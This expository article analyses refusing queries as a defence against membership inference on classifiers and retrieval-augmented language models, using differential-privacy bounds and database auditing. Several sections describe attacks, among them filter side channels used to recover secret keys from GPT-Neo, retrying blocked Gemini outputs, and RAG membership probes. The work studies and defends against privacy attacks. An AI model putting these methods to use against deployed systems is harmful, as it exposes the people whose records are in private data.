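# Trade-offs of rejecting queries as a defence against membership inference

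## Membership inference and the option not to answer

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from a machine-learning system's responses whether a given record is in the system's private data. That data may be a model's training set or a database that the system searches each time it answers. A record in the private data is called a member, and any other record is a non-member. One defence is to refuse queries that look like membership tests, which adds a rejection, written ⊥, to the system's possible outputs.

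Genomics researchers had studied how to detect one person's data in pooled statistics before Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the problem to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In their example of harm, a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease to work out the right dose of a medicine. Someone who has a neighbour's test results but not the diagnosis can learn that the neighbour has the disease by finding out that those results were in the training set, even if the model never outputs any of the record. In tests on hospital discharge data from Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail records, its median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively.

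Membership inference concerns the extra risk that people run because their own records are in a model's training data. If a model links a visible trait to a gene, anyone can also draw conclusions about every carrier of the trait, including people whose data the model's owner never held. Shokri and colleagues set this kind of inference aside because any model that generalises allows it.

### The membership game

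*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on tails, a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses how the coin landed.

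Because the coin is fair, a blind guess wins half the time, which sets the baseline. Drawing both records from the same population is equally important. If every member were over sixty and every non-member under thirty, an attacker could win without using the model, and the score would not measure leakage. The attacker has the record from the start and only has to determine whether it is in the data.

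*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the membership inference game to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents fetched from a database. The challenger picks a document from inside or outside the database. The attacker sees the system's response to a query and has to decide whether the document was in the database.

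### Why models leak

Training adjusts a model until its errors on the training records are small, so the model usually does better on those records than on new ones, with higher confidence in the correct labels. When the difference is large, the model has overfitted.

Even a crude attack can use this. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, take as their baseline an attacker who calls every misclassified record a non-member and every other record a member. In the coin game that attacker is right with probability

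1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

A model with 100% accuracy on its training data and 92% on new data therefore gives the attacker 54%, for one query per record.

Overfitting is enough to cause a leak, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it is not necessary. They built a training procedure that barely overfits and yet produces a model whose answers reveal membership exactly. They deliberately designed the procedure to leak, so it is poor evidence of how much ordinary, well-fitted models leak. But it shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that a model is safe.

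Training records also tend to have more stable labels. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that receive different labels. In logistic regression, the simplest case, confidence rises steadily with distance from this boundary, so anyone who can measure the distance can work out the confidence score. The relationship is less regular in deep networks, but Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that members also lie further from the boundary than non-members in image classifiers, so it takes a larger change to the input to flip their labels.

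### Scores, labels and retrieved documents

An attacker's options depend on what the system returns. A score-based attack uses the model's confidence in each possible label. The obvious countermeasure is to make the scores less precise or to return only the label.

Withholding confidence scores proved to be a weak countermeasure. A label-only attack sends altered copies of a record and observes how often the predicted label stays the same. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that such attacks matched score-based ones on images, and came within four percentage points of them on other kinds of data when the attacker could send 10,000 queries. The attack's accuracy also hardly changed against MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores but leaves the predicted label alone. In both cases the label still revealed membership information, which is a risk for any defence that withholds only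 part of a system's output.

According to *OSLO* (2024), label-only attacks typically need many queries and perform poorly when the attacker can tolerate few false positives, although later work has reduced the number of queries.

In attacks on a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) database, a document is a member if it is in the database, whether or not the language model was trained on it. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) describes the usual design. The operator splits the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, fetches the nearest few chunks and gives them to the language model along with the question.

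This leak comes from retrieval rather than overfitting. If the target document is in the database, a query about it will probably fetch it, and the answer will draw on it. If the document is absent, the system has to rely on other documents or general knowledge, or admit that it has no answer. Anderson and colleagues asked the system whether a passage appeared in the retrieved text. About 6% of the outputs contained neither a yes nor a no, and even this early attack counted such non-answers as signs that the passage was not in the database. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a document's owner can use the technique legitimately, to show that someone has taken the document without permission.

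### Measuring an attack

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it calls members, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it calls members. Yeom and colleagues define the attack's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the coin game, this equals twice the probability of winning, minus one. The advantage is zero if the attack does no better than guessing and one if it is always right.

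Most attacks score each record and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the curve in one number. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

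Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that averages of this kind hide what matters for privacy. For example, two attacks might each be tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. A concentrated attack identifies 100 particular members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while a diffuse attack does slightly better than chance on every record but is never certain.

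| Measure | Concentrated attack | Diffuse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.25% | 50.25% |
| Attack advantage | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| Members named at a 0.1% false-positive rate | about 110 | about 10 |

The two attacks have the same accuracy and advantage, and both look harmless by these measures. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which allows ten false positives, the concentrated attack correctly identifies about 110 members, while the diffuse attack identifies about ten, no better than random guessing. A hospital that reported only accuracy would have missed a hundred exposed patients. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

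Base rates are another reason to prefer it, because real attackers seldom face equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 are in the data. With a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker names 50 members and 4,995 non-members. Only about 1% of the accusations are correct, even though the attack's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is a respectable 0.45.

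Real attacks show the same split. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier with 92% test accuracy and attacked it by labelling a record a member if the model's loss on it (roughly, its error) was low. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Of the 1% of records it ranked most likely to be members, only 48% were members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found none. Its confident predictions were reliable only for non-members. Their likelihood-ratio attack, which compares models trained with and without the record, found ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks had.

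The RAG literature still relies on the AUC. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.991 with five natural-sounding questions per document, which leaves little doubt that the threat is serious. But the AUC doesn't show how many documents an attacker could identify as members with near certainty. In principle, an attack with that AUC could find no members until its false-positive rate reached 0.9%.

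### The option to reject

The idea of a model that may decline to answer is much older than membership inference. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Its purpose was to avoid mistakes. In medical diagnosis, for instance, a wrong prediction can do serious harm, so it is better to pass a doubtful case to a human expert.

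The usual rejection rule has two parts, a score and a threshold. Write h(x) for the model's ordinary answer to a query x, c(x) for its confidence in that answer, and τ for the threshold. The system then returns

- h(x) if c(x) ≥ τ,
- ⊥ if c(x) < τ.

Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those queries. Suppose a model answers 1,000 queries and gets 900 right. Its operator then sets τ so that the system rejects the 200 least confident answers, of which 60 were wrong and 140 were correct. Coverage falls to 80%. The remaining 800 answers contain 40 errors, so selective accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Raising τ further would normally increase selective accuracy and reduce coverage. The two numbers should be reported together, because a system that answers almost nothing can still have very high selective accuracy.

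Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the right answer, for example because sick and healthy patients have overlapping test results. More data of the same sort may not help. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training set, such as readings from a broken sensor. A novelty rule can screen queries against known data before they reach the model, whereas an ambiguity rule normally needs the model's answer, or at least the confidence attached to it.

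The usual grounds for rejecting a query, that the model is likely to be wrong or that the input is novel, do not apply well when the goal is privacy. A query that threatens a member's privacy is often one that the model answers correctly and with high confidence, so a rule designed to catch errors would not reject it. The query is not novel either, because it matches or closely resembles a private record. Rejection can also leak membership itself, since an attacker who receives ⊥ treats it as one more response to interpret, whereas a doctor would look at the case again.

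### The bound from differential privacy

Rejection is a heuristic, and it helps to have a standard against which to judge it. Differential privacy is the usual one. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the definition in its common form. Take a randomised algorithm A and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

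Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that this worst-case guarantee holds even against an attacker who already knows every other record.

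A limit on membership inference follows almost at once. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member". If D contains the target record and D′ does not, the left-hand probability is the true-positive rate and the right-hand one is the false-positive rate. So for any attack whatever,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use this inequality to cap the attack advantage at 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.273% of the members, and its advantage at any threshold is at most about 0.63. An earlier cap by Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is uninformative at ε = 1 because it equals 1.72 and advantage cannot exceed 1. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that when δ is zero and the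 attacker starts from even odds, the probability the attacker assigns to membership cannot rise above 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which is 73% at ε = 1.

The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, and the inequality no longer constrains an attacker at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack may still do little better than guessing. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a model on shopping records with ε = 10, and their attack found 7.8% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, where guessing would have found 5%. They concede that the attack was simple, so the true leakage lies somewhere between their result and the theoretical limit.

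This kind of protection can greatly reduce accuracy. Cyffers reports that on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the best models without privacy reach about 90% accuracy, while a fully private model with ε = 8 reaches 39.2%. An operator may therefore prefer to refuse a few queries.

A system can combine differential privacy with query rejection, but the privacy guarantee does not automatically cover the refusals. Differential privacy survives any later processing that does not use the private data again. If a hospital trains its model with differential privacy and then rejects queries based only on the model's confidence and a threshold chosen without the patients' records, the bound still holds when refusals (⊥) are included among the outputs. If the rejection rule compares each query with the patients' records, it uses the private data again, and the bound does not cover what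 the refusals reveal unless the rule is also differentially private.

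## What a rejection hides and what it reveals

A rejection withholds an answer that might have revealed a record's membership, but the attacker still learns that the system refused. How useful this is to the attacker depends on two rates. The member rejection rate, r1, is the share of attack queries the system refuses when the target record is a member. The non-member rejection rate, r0, is the share it refuses when the target is not a member.

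### The best attack with one query

Suppose the attacker sends one query about a target record and sees one response y, which may be a rejection (⊥). Let p1(y) be the probability of that response if the target is a member, and p0(y) the probability if it is not. Any attack amounts to a list of responses that the attacker treats as signs of membership. Its true-positive rate is the sum of p1(y) over the list and its false-positive rate is the sum of p0(y), so its advantage is the sum of p1(y) − p0(y). The best list contains exactly the responses that are more likely for members than for non-members.

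Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the surplus on the list equals the deficit off it. The best advantage is therefore half the total absolute difference. Since ⊥ has probability r1 in one case and r0 in the other, it can stand apart from the rest:

best advantage = ½ × ( |r1 − r0| + Σ |p1(y) − p0(y)| ),

where the sum runs over the answered outputs only.

The attacker's greatest possible advantage is at least |r1 − r0|, where r1 and r0 are the rejection rates for members and non-members, because an attacker can achieve that much just by checking whether each query was answered. The formula gives the same bound, since the answered outputs have total probability 1 − r1 for members and 1 − r0 for non-members, so their absolute differences must add up to at least |r1 − r0|. If a system refuses 60% of attack queries about members and 10% of those about non-members, the attacker can achieve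 an advantage of at least 0.5 even if every answer is worthless.

Rejection rules can behave very differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a RAG system's answer includes a telling detail from the target document 70% of the time when the document is in the database, and 10% of the time when it isn't, because other sources sometimes contain the same detail. Without a defence, the attacker's advantage is 0.6.

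| Rejection rule | r1 | r0 | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Refuse half of all queries at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refuse queries worded like membership tests, catching 80% of them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Refuse whenever the answer would contain the detail | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Refuse queries that closely match a stored document | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Refusing whenever the answer would contain the detail that hints at membership, which seems the most natural rule, achieves nothing, because the attacker reads the refusal (⊥) exactly as they would have read the detail. Refusing whenever a query closely matches a document is worse than having no defence, because it replaces an unreliable sign of membership with a reliable one. The rules based on wording and on matching documents are assumed to ignore what the answer would have been.

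An operator can often predict from a rejection rule's inputs whether it can raise the attacker's advantage. A rule that uses only the query, random numbers and the response the attacker would otherwise have received cannot do so, because the attacker could have applied the same rule themselves. A rule that compares the query with the private documents can raise the advantage, because it adds information that the answer did not contain. If a classifier returns only labels but refuses when its hidden confidence is low, its refusals can also help the attacker, since each one discloses something about the confidence score.

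### Equal rejection rates

Rejection works best when r1 and r0 are both equal to some rate r and the decision is independent of the answer. The refusal itself then carries no information. Every answered output becomes less likely by the same factor, 1 − r, whether or not the target is a member, so

advantage with rejection = (1 − r) × advantage without it.

With an original advantage of 0.6 and r = 0.5, the advantage falls to 0.3.

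Refusing members and non-members at equal rates may not reduce the attacker's advantage if refusals depend on what the answer would have contained. In the RAG example, suppose that the system refuses 30% of attack queries for both members and non-members, but that none of the withheld answers would have contained the telling detail. The detail still appears in 70% of responses for members and 10% for non-members, so the advantage is still 0.6.

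The factor 1 − r also overstates the protection for the people most at risk, those whom an attacker can identify at a low false-positive rate. Refusing half of the queries also halves the attacker's false positives, so an attacker who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1% can use the threshold that used to give 0.2%. If the original attack found 10% of members at 0.1% and 16% at 0.2%, it now finds half of 16%, or 8%. The number of members exposed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has fallen by only a fifth, even though the advantage has halved.

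### Retries

All of this assumes that the attacker sends each query once. If the system draws a fresh random number for every query, an attacker who gets ⊥ can send the same query again. With r = 0.5, three tries get an answer with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which raises the advantage from 0.3 to 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525. After ten tries it is 0.599. Refusing more often only delays this. At r = 0.9, a single query gives an advantage of 0.06, but 22 tries raise it to 0.54. These figures assume that the system's answer to a given query never changes. If the answers vary, the attacker can also learn from the variation, and the advantage may exceed 0.6.

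Something similar happens in Google's Gemini interface, which stops some outputs and returns the code RECITATION. Google Cloud's documentation explains this code as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations". In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user points out that sending the same prompt again may produce an unblocked response. This is because the model samples new text each time, and the block applies to that text, not the prompt.

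The obvious fix is for the operator to compute the "random" number from the query itself with a secret key, so that a repeated query always gets the same decision. Three tries then give the attacker no more advantage than one, and the average advantage stays at 0.3. But that average now covers two different groups of records. The attacker's query is always rejected for half of the records and always answered for the other half, where the attacker has the full advantage of 0.6.

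An attacker who can change the query slightly can also get around a fixed decision. Label-only attacks rely on altered copies of a record, and the RAG attack of Nguyen and colleagues asks five different questions about each document. If the system refuses each of five questions independently with probability one half, the chance that it refuses all five is about 3%. To do better, the system has to recognise that different queries concern the same record. It can compare them with one another or with the private data, but either comparison can create a new leak.

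### Refusals in statistical databases

Database researchers encountered this problem well before anyone attacked a neural network. A statistical database reports statistics about groups, such as a sum or a maximum, while keeping individual values secret. Before the database answers a query, a program called an auditor checks whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose a secret value. If so, it rejects the query.

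*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example due to Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and receives 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 7, the numbers might be 7, 7 and 1 or 7, 5 and 3, in any order, so the answer would not determine any one of them and the auditor would have no reason to refuse. If the largest is exactly 5, all three must be 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal, just as they could have from an answer.

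A refusal can also disclose data when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any of them to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and is refused, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers. The auditor checks only its earlier answers, of which there are none, and replies that the sum is 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor disclosed all three values with one harmless-looking answer because it did not account for what its refusal had revealed.

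Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), whose journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if its decision to answer or refuse depends only on the new query and the earlier queries and answers. The user already knows all of these, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example with the sum of 15, a simulatable auditor would refuse the question about the maximum whatever the numbers were, because 5 is a possible answer and would be a disclosure. If the numbers were 1, 5 and 9, the user would lose a harmless answer.

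The same idea applies to a rejection rule for membership inference. If the system decides using only the query, what the asker has already received and public information, then at each step the chance of refusal is the same whether or not the target is a member. A classifier trained on public examples of membership tests meets this condition, but a search for near matches among the private records does not. A threshold on the model's confidence meets it only if users can already see that confidence.

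The other half of the guarantee is harder to carry over. A simulatable auditor answers only when no possible answer would disclose a secret, which is a very demanding standard for a yes-or-no secret like membership. Shmatikov points out that if two hidden values are each 0 or 1, their sum might be 2, which would reveal both. An auditor that considered every possible answer would have to refuse all such sums. A membership defence that strict would refuse nearly every useful query about a private record. Making refusals predictable stops them from leaking, but the remaining answers can leak as much as before.

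A rejection rule can depend a little on the secret data and still protect privacy, as long as the operator can bound what the dependence reveals. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) takes a similar approach for sums, maxima, minima and other statistics. The auditor works out what each refusal discloses and takes that into account in later decisions, which would have prevented the disclosure in Shmatikov's second example. This is much harder to do for a neural network, because nobody can list the datasets consistent with a given set of answers.

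### Filters that block training text

The clearest demonstration in machine learning comes from Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), who showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a filter meant to protect privacy can leak more than the model it protects. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so some systems use a filter that checks the output against the training text as the model writes and blocks any sequence that matches.

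If the filter works perfectly, any passage the system produces cannot be in the training data, which gives the attacker a flawless test for non-membership. Inferring membership from a failure to produce a passage is less certain, because the model may simply assign that passage a low probability. Debenedetti and colleagues removed most of that doubt by arranging the context so that an unfiltered model would almost always produce the passage, so a failure is probably caused by the filter. In the terms used above, r1 is close to 1, r0 is close to 0, and the advantage is close to its maximum.

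They tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, with a filter they built from every 20-token sequence in the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). To stand in for private records, they added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter. Their test was more than 99.9% accurate at telling whether a candidate continuation was in the filter's data. By repeating the test token by token, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key. The models had never trained on those keys, so the whole leak came from the filter. The success rate was almost the same for a model with 125 million parameters as for one with 2.7 billion.

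Debenedetti and colleagues also found weaker evidence in a commercial product, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had a filter of this kind whose details were secret. They tested code added to a popular open-source project at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub last collected training data around then. Other OpenAI models had the same cut-off date. Some of the older code also got through or gave a misleading result, apparently because the filter looked for approximate matches. The experiment dated the training set convincingly, but it could not show how accurate the attack was for any single file.

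#### Why private training does not help

An operator might hope to close the leak by training the model with differential privacy. The definition shows why this fails. Take a passage that occurs in only one training record, and consider the event that the system outputs it. Without the record, this happens with some probability p. With the record, the filter brings the probability down to zero. Differential privacy would require

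p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

so p could be no larger than δ, which is normally tiny. An attacker who can push p close to 1 violates the inequality for every value of ε. How the operator trained the model does not enter the calculation. The rule that post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) restates, is no help here, because the filter looks up the private text again.

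Debenedetti and colleagues measured the loss of privacy in a related case, where the operator removes near-duplicates from the data before private training. They planted 256 near-copies of one image, so that the image's presence changed which copies were kept. Their attack showed that ε for the whole pipeline was at least 7.5 when analysis of the training step alone gave 1, and at least 22 when it gave 3.

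If a model was trained with differential privacy, it may be better to leave the filter out. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma language model trained this way. Its developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some. Although the test doesn't cover membership inference in general, it does cover copying, which such a filter is meant to prevent.

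#### Later evidence

Filters against verbatim copying have since become common. Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* that both GPT and Claude models used output filters and refusal training to avoid reproducing news articles. Google discloses the intervention with a RECITATION code. Martin_Phee complained about a sudden run of these codes in the developer forum thread *RECITATION just started out the blue*, and someone replied that the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the model's training data.

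Not every such code proves membership. Users in the other forum thread found that the code also appeared when the model transcribed long runs of repeated syllables. In an undated post, *finishReason*, a developer reports it for a Gemini 3 model that was summarising contracts and court papers uploaded by the developer's customers. These reports are anecdotal and give no rates. Such false alarms raise r0, which makes a refusal less informative, but they also mean that honest users have their queries refused.

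A similar problem arises in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, for example because someone has asked for their records to be removed. *ICCU* (2026) includes a version that refuses queries about the data to be forgotten. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, it refused at least 92.5% of queries about the forgotten authors and few about the others. It also refused more than 93% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, compared with less than 4% of questions on a general knowledge test.

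*ICCU* presents the gap as a success, and it is one for unlearning. But someone testing for membership could use the same gap to identify records the operator had been asked to remove. How serious this is depends on how often the filter would refuse queries about similar people who were never in the data. Refusal rates for retained authors and general knowledge questions do not measure that.

*MUSE* (2024), an evaluation of eight unlearning methods, compared removed text with unseen text, but it measured the model's probabilities rather than its refusals. A model retrained without the removed text gives it probabilities much like those of other unseen text. Most of the unlearning methods did not achieve this. Some left the removed text too probable, and others suppressed it so strongly that it became less probable than unseen text. Either way, an attacker could tell that the text had once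 been in the training data.

### Making a refusal less informative

The most direct way to reduce the leak is to bring r1, the refusal rate for members, closer to r0, the rate for non-members. A simulatable rule makes them equal for every query because it decides without using the private data. An operator who does use the private data must check the ratio of the two rates as well as the difference. Suppose that r1 is 1% and r0 is 0.01%. The difference adds less than 0.01 to the attack's advantage, but an attacker who tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and names everyone whose query is refused will make about 100 correct identifications and one false accusation. An r1 of 100%, as with a perfect filter on training text, is also dangerous because any answer proves that the target is not a member.

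If the decision has to depend on private records, the operator can randomise it with a differentially private mechanism, so that a match changes the probability of a refusal but doesn't determine it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, r1 could then be at most about 2.7 times r0. Each fresh decision about the same record weakens the privacy guarantee, so retries remain a problem unless the system limits or keeps track of them.

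The operator can also replace the visible refusal with an ordinary-looking answer. In the RAG example, refusing whenever the telling detail would appear left the attacker's advantage at 0.6. If the system instead gave the answer it gives when the detail is missing, every response would look the same and the advantage would be zero. In general, merging ⊥ with an ordinary answer can never help the attacker, because it leaves fewer responses to tell apart. However, honest users may receive a poorer answer without knowing it.

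A reply that looks ordinary can still leak information. The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues studied replaced a blocked token with the next most likely one instead of refusing, but an attacker who knew what should have come next could still detect the filter. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, which studies databases whose public entries can reveal sensitive ones, sets the stricter standard of full deniability, under which the asker learns nothing about the sensitive data. For membership inference, the substitute must therefore be the answer the system would have given if the record had never been there. A RAG system can approximate this by hiding the matching document and answering from the rest, but a trained model has no comparably simple way to exclude one record.

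## Rejecting queries that come too close to one private record

A query that tests for one document usually resembles that document much more than anything else in the database. A RAG system already measures these resemblances to decide which documents to fetch, so an operator can also use them to detect membership tests. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on this idea, called Mirabel. Because Mirabel compares queries with the private documents, refusing the queries it flags could reveal membership. Choi and colleagues therefore hide the matching document from the language model and let the model answer from the others.

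### How Mirabel sets its threshold

For each query, Mirabel goes through four steps:

1. Compute the similarity between the query's vector and the vector of each of the n documents.
2. Set aside the largest similarity and note which document it belongs to.
3. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the remaining similarities.
4. Flag the query if the largest similarity exceeds a threshold τ.

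The threshold is

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)).

The formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent draws from a normal distribution. The first two terms estimate where the largest similarity would fall if no document stood out, and the last term adds a margin. The significance level ρ, which Choi and colleagues set to 5%, is meant to be the share of ordinary queries that exceed the threshold by chance.

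Suppose a database holds 2,520 documents, about as many as in one of the paper's tests, and a query has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.06. Then √(2 ln n) is about 3.96, and the first two terms come to 0.40 + 0.06 × 3.96 ≈ 0.637. With ρ = 0.05, c is about 2.97, so the margin is 2.97 × 0.06/3.96 ≈ 0.045 and the threshold is about 0.68. Mirabel would flag the query if its best match scored 0.75, but at 0.65 the system would answer as usual.

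The threshold changes little with ρ. Lowering ρ to 1% raises it to 0.71, and raising ρ to 20% lowers it to 0.66. With the same mean and spread, a database of 137,000 documents would have a threshold of 0.73.

ρ is a poor guide to how many ordinary queries Mirabel will flag. Choi and colleagues simplify the formula in a way that makes the threshold higher than ρ implies. If the 2,520 similarities were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would pass 0.68 only about 0.3% of the time. But similarities in a real database are not independent draws. A good search often finds one document that stands out because it answers the question.

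To support the assumption, Choi and colleagues ran a standard test of normality on the similarities. For benign queries the average p-value was 0.469, which gives no reason to doubt a normal distribution. For attack queries it was below 0.03, and it rose above 0.2 once they removed the largest similarity. This fits their account of attack queries, but the benign average could still include a minority of queries that also have one unusually close match.

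### How many other queries Mirabel flags

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel against three attacks on three public collections of scientific and medical documents (NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID). S²MIA and the mask-based attack (MBA) each send one query per document, with recognisable wording. The Interrogation Attack (IA), from *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025), asks 30 ordinary-looking questions about each document.

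Half of the queries in the detection test were attacks on documents in the database. The other half, which Mirabel was supposed to ignore, were a mixture of benign queries and attacks on absent documents. Against S²MIA on NFCorpus, Mirabel flagged every attack on a document in the database (recall 1.000), and its accuracy was 0.844. Because the halves were the same size, accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in each half, so the share for the second half must be 0.688. Mirabel therefore flagged 31% of the queries it should have ignored, although ρ was 5%.

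The published precision for this test, 0.762, agrees with that calculation, and the other S²MIA and MBA results are also consistent, but the three IA results are not. On NFCorpus, for example, the paper lists a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 0.817, which would give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.855, but the listed F1 is 0.750. The IA results would be consistent if the columns labelled F1, precision and recall contained precision, recall and F1, respectively. Mirabel's recall against IA would then be 89.6% on NFCorpus, 92.8% on SCIDOCS and 67.0% on TREC-COVID. A second test that left out the attacks on absent documents gave similar figures of 89.5%, 89.4% and 62.0%.

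In the second test, Mirabel also flagged about 25% of benign queries on NFCorpus, 26% on SCIDOCS and none on TREC-COVID. The TREC-COVID result comes from only 50 queries, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Choi and colleagues do not state how many of the queries in the mixed half were benign, but the number can be worked out from their results for a different detector. They asked GPT-4o to judge queries by their wording alone, so it could not tell whether the target was in the database. Against MBA on NFCorpus, GPT-4o flagged 99% of attack queries about members, 8% of benign queries and 53% of the mixed half. Since 53% is midway between 8% and 99%, about half of the mixture must have been benign. The same calculation gives about half on the other collections.

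Given the overall figure of 31% and the 25% of benign queries flagged, Mirabel must have flagged about 36% of MBA queries about absent documents on NFCorpus. If the system refused every flagged query, the non-member rejection rate, r0, would be about 36%, and the member rejection rate, r1, would equal the recall of 100%.

### Hiding the document instead of refusing

When Mirabel flags a query, the system removes the closest document and retrieves from the rest. If it normally gives the language model the three best matches, it now gives the second, third and fourth. The answer should then be close to the one the system would have given if the document had never been in the database.

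Choi and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Attackers might learn from refusals which phrases the filter catches, and an attack fails only if responses about members and non-members look alike. The second reason is stronger, and their data can be used to test the alternative.

Without a defence, MBA was 87.7% accurate on NFCorpus, an advantage of about 0.75. Suppose the system refused every query that Mirabel flagged. If Mirabel flagged all attack queries about member documents (r1 = 1) and a fraction r0 of those about non-members, an attacker who took each refusal as a sign of membership would have an advantage of 1 − r0. Refusing would therefore help the attacker unless r0 exceeded about 0.25. At the inferred r0 of 0.36, refusing would lower the attack's accuracy only to 82%. Hiding the document lowered it to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

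The table extends this comparison to both single-query attacks. The r0 values assume that half of the mixed queries were benign. The figures for refusing are the accuracy an attacker could achieve just by checking whether the system answered, so a better attack might be more accurate.

| Attack | Documents | r1 | r0 | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy if refusing | Accuracy if hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
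| S²MIA | NFCorpus | 1.00 | 0.38 | 69% | 81% | 52% |
| S²MIA | SCIDOCS | 0.99 | 0.31 | 63% | 84% | 51% |
| S²MIA | TREC-COVID | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62% | 80% | 52% |
| MBA | NFCorpus | 1.00 | 0.36 | 88% | 82% | 48% |
| MBA | SCIDOCS | 1.00 | 0.32 | 91% | 84% | 60% |
| MBA | TREC-COVID | 0.99 | 0.00 | 81% | 99.5% | 64% |

Refusing queries would have made S²MIA, the weaker attack, considerably stronger on all three collections. On TREC-COVID, it would also have made MBA almost perfect, because Mirabel separated members from non-members better than MBA did. A more accurate detector makes refusals more dangerous because each refusal reveals the detector's finding to the attacker.

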